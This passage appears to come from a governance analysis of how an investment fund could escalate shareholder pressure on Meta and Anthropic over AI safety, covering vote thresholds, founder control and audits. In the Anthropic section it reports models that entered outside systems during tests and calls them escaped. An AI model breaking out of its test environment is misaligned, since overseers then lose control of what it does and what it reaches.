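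Suppose the fund's proposal had received 10% of the vote, as the one on training data did. Without the founder's votes, support would have been roughly 27%, short of the fund's 30% threshold, and the fund would have to file again for 2027. If support stayed the same, Meta could exclude the proposal in 2028 for falling below 15% after two votes. That would trigger the third step, and the fund would ask for an audit about two and a half years after the first bad grade. With a threshold of 25%, it could have asked in late 2026.

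In summer 2026 Meta's score rose to 1.32, which is 0.02 points above the level that starts scrutiny. If the same level also ended scrutiny, that rise would have closed the inquiry. Because leaving the ladder requires a higher score, Meta would stay where it was, and the incident it confirmed that summer would give the fund another reason to ask questions.

The third step would be weak at Meta, because Zuckerberg can re-elect any director the fund opposes. If Meta refused an audit, the fund would need the states or the European Commission to take an interest. It could at least give them a dated record of what it had asked and how Meta had replied.

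#### Anthropic

Anthropic's score of 2.66 is well above 1.3, so under a ladder based on grades alone, the company would have faced no closer scrutiny. Two events in 2026 would still have triggered the first step: the company weakened its promise to pause, and it disclosed that its models had entered outside systems during tests. From November, the fund could have written to Anthropic as a shareholder.

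The fund might reasonably decide that Anthropic had answered well about the escaped models and badly about the promise. It would then file a proposal asking the company to state what would make it pause. If 30% of outside votes supported the proposal, Anthropic would report total support of only about 13%, since the founders hold roughly 58% of the votes. Under the fund's policy, that result would be enough for the third step unless the company responded within six months, though a newspaper would probably call it a heavy defeat.

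Votes against Anthropic's directors would achieve little, since the founders can outvote public shareholders. The request for an audit would have a better chance, because Anthropic has already shown some willingness to admit outside evaluators. But an auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop on its own. It could accept and pass the audit, ending the fund's escalation, without restoring the promise whose removal prompted the fund to write.
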